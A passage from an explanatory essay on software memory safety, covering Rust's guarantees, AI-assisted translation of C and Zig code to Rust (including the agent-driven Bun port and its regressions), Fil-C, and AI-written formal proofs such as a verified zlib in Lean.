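    let names = vec![String::from("Ada")];
    first = &names[0];
}                        // the list is released here
println!("{first}");     // so this line would read released memory
```

The Rust compiler rejects this program. An equivalent program in C would usually compile, and might print the right name until something else reused the memory. Rust also stops a running program if it tries to read or write beyond the end of a list.

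These guarantees do not fully cover code that programmers mark as `unsafe`, which can perform operations the compiler cannot check, such as calling a library written in C. A mistake there can also undermine the safe code around it. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) describes how a Microsoft research group used an AI system to find such mistakes in the library that nearly every Rust program uses.

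Memory safety also doesn't ensure that a program enforces the right rules. The gym's booking service could still have cancelled a stranger's reservation if it had been written in Rust. One release of Rustls, a Rust library for encrypted connections, fixed four security flaws, according to Phoronix's *Rustls 0.23.46 Released With Four Security Fixes*. None was a memory error, and one of them could write secret keys to a log file.

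### The Great Refactor and TRACTOR

*The Great Refactor* (Bradley and Sastry, 2025), published by the think tank Institute for Progress, proposes a new research organisation that would use AI to translate 100 million lines of critical open-source code into Rust by 2030, for $100 million. The case for it is that memory flaws are common and dangerous, and that AI has made it affordable to remove them from code that nobody would pay people to rewrite.

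DARPA is funding research on the same problem through its TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust) programme. An older tool, C2Rust, already converts C automatically, but it keeps C's way of handling memory, so most of the resulting Rust is `unsafe`. DARPA wants the kind of code a skilled Rust programmer would write. To produce it, a tool must work out facts that are missing from the C code, such as which part of the program is responsible for freeing each piece of memory. One TRACTOR project, ForCLift, led from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, aims to combine language models with formal methods, which can check that the translation behaves like the original.

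Google's experience with Android raises doubts about translating all existing code. In *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024), Vander Stoep and Rebert reported that memory flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Google achieved this mainly by writing new code in memory-safe languages and leaving most old code alone. Old code tends to get safer as people find and fix its flaws, so a rewrite may replace the code that least needs replacing. That argument is weaker now that models are good at finding flaws that people missed. The kernel flaw that Anthropic reported, for example, had been there since Linux 4.4, released in 2016.

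### The Bun port

The largest well-documented translation so far is the port of Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from Zig to Rust. Zig is a newer language that, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes the port. Sumner, who created Bun, wanted to stop fixing the same kinds of memory error one at a time.

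Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide that matched patterns in Zig to patterns in Rust. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data should last, and he tried the method on three files. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the corrections. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once. None of the code worked at first, so the agents worked through some 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests.

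The agents converted 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days, and the model use cost about $165,000. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run against both versions. On one Linux system, there were 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the port only when every test passed on Linux, macOS and Windows, and says nobody deleted or skipped any.

The code needed more work after the 11 days before it could be released. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, found in late July that staff and agents were still working heavily on it and that 2,475 proposed changes from Bun's automated account were waiting. He put the total cost at close to $800,000, an estimate that assumes $10,000 a day. The first stable version, *Bun 1.4* (2026), came out on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge.

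The translation cost about 31 cents a line by Sumner's figure, well below the Great Refactor's budget, and about $1.50 by Lockwood's. Bun was also an unusually good candidate, because it had thorough tests that did not depend on the old language and an engineer who knew the code well, while many old C libraries have neither.

### Whether the port made Bun more secure

Sumner's evidence is mainly about reliability. The new version fixed 128 bugs that he could reproduce in the old one, including crashes and memory leaks. In one test that built the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 MB to 609 MB. Claude also did 11 rounds of security review, and the team addressed the findings. But Sumner doesn't report how many security flaws Bun had before and after the port, so any claim that it became more secure is an inference from what Rust prevents.

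One of the port's mistakes supports that inference. Agents left a placeholder value in the code that handles file names, which made it possible to trigger an error inherited from the Zig version. The Rust program stopped when a check detected an attempt to use a position beyond the end of a list. On macOS and Linux, the Zig version ran without that check, so it could have overwritten other memory.

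Much of Bun still lacks Rust's memory-safety protection. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which AI generated in May, counted 13,365 `unsafe` blocks and classified about 9,300 as convertible to safe code. It also found functions labelled as safe that were not. In July the code still contained about 13,000 uses of `unsafe`, covering 4% of its lines. Bun also includes large C and C++ libraries, which the port left unchanged. Hacktron's *Node2Shell* describes a critical memory flaw in one of them, a decompression library from Google. The flaw affected Bun up to version 1.4.4, including the first Rust releases.

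The port also introduced 19 known regressions, things that had worked before and then broke. Sumner says most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Bun's developers had put a necessary step inside a Zig `assert`, a statement that checks whether something is true. Zig runs that step in every version of the program. Rust leaves its nearest equivalent, `debug_assert!`, out of the version that users receive, so the step no longer ran there.

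The team has fixed all 19, but nobody knows how many similar errors remain. Liu (2026) objects that Claude both wrote and reviewed the code, so no person has read all of it, and that passing tests is little evidence of how the code handles errors or behaves under stress. Sumner did read many of the files side by side. Claude Code has also run on the Rust version since June, so that version has had a great deal of ordinary use, but this rarely resembles an attack.

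### Logic errors in rewritten software

People can make the same kind of mistake when they rewrite software. Sudo is the standard Unix command for running something as an administrator, so a flaw in it can give an attacker control of the whole machine. Programmers rewrote it in Rust as sudo-rs, which Ubuntu made the default in October 2025. A month later, its maintainers fixed two vulnerabilities. If a user began typing a password and the prompt timed out, the typed characters could appear on the screen. Under certain settings, sudo-rs also recorded the wrong user as having logged in, which could let someone skip a password check.

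Rust could not have caught either mistake, because both programs handled memory correctly while following the wrong rule. But the original sudo has had serious flaws too, including a memory error, announced by the security company Qualys in 2021, that had let any local user become an administrator for nearly ten years. Accepting two fairly limited logic errors to avoid flaws like that one seems a reasonable trade, provided the maintainers keep finding and fixing such errors.

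Maintenance may be the bigger problem for translations made by outsiders. Several people have used AI to produce Rust versions of curl. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Stenberg points out that curl's developers still fix bugs and vulnerabilities every month, and asks whether the copies will keep up. A translation that falls behind could be free of memory errors and still contain flaws that curl's developers have already fixed.

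### Fil-C: keeping the old code

Fil-C, a compiler by Filip Pizlo, makes existing C and C++ programs memory-safe with few or no changes to their source code. It attaches a hidden capability to every pointer, the value a program uses to locate something in memory. The capability determines which memory the program may use through that pointer, as in Hardy's proposal for files. If the program tries to read or write outside that memory, or in memory it has already released, Fil-C stops it.

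This avoids the errors that come with a rewrite, because the program's logic stays the same. It would also cover libraries like the decompression code in Bun, so an out-of-bounds write there would end the program instead of corrupting its memory. An attacker could still crash the program, and any existing logic errors would remain.

Fil-C's main drawback is speed, because the checks it adds at run time can make a program several times slower in bad cases. All of the program's libraries must also be compiled with Fil-C. The slowdown may be acceptable for a tool that runs briefly, such as sudo, but much less so for a browser or a busy database. Fil-C therefore seems the better first choice for old programs that are already fast enough and have few tests, while translation makes more sense where speed matters and good tests exist.

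### Proving that a program is correct

A proof can cover every possible input to a program, whereas tests check only some. To get a proof, somebody first writes a specification, a mathematical statement of what the program must do. A person or a model then writes a proof that the program meets the specification, and a small piece of software called a proof checker examines every step. The checker rejects any step that does not follow, so the proof's author does not have to be reliable. This makes proof a good fit for AI, which can try many times.

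Until recently, such proofs were rare because they took so much labour. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) described the first complete proof for a general-purpose operating-system kernel. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took about 20 person-years. The proof assumed that the hardware and some low-level code worked correctly, and it did not cover leaks through timing, one of the covert channels that Lampson had described.

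AI has reduced that labour a great deal. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof language Lean, describes a project by his colleague Kim Morrison. With little human guidance, Claude rewrote zlib, a compression library found in a vast range of software, as a program in Lean. The new version passed the library's existing tests. Claude also proved that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original. In simplified form, the theorem is:

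```
for all data:   decompress(compress(data)) = data
```

This is a strong result, since no set of tests could cover all possible data. But the theorem alone does not show that files get smaller, because a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged would also satisfy it.

The more serious gap is that the theorem covers only files produced by the library's own compressor, and an attacker can make a file by other means. Given such a file, a decompressor could run forever or fill the computer's memory without contradicting the theorem. To rule that out, the specification would need a further statement, for example that decompression always finishes and never produces more than a set amount of data.

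A proof also covers only the code it is about. Kiran Gopinathan, a researcher in program verification, later used Claude to fuzz the Lean library and found two bugs, which he described in a 2026 blog post. One was in the library's archive reader, which nobody had verified. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program relies on. He found no memory errors in the verified code, which suggests that the proof was useful.

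As AI makes proofs easier to produce, writing the specification becomes a larger part of the security work. A proof checker cannot detect that a specification omits something important, and a model that writes both the specification and the program may make the same omission in each. A person who knows what the software is for should therefore read the specification, which is usually much shorter than the program. The best early candidates for proof are small components whose rules can be stated precisely, such as a proxy that must never forward a request to an address outside its allowlist. But proving that rule would not have prevented the Cowork leak, because the address involved was on the allowlist.
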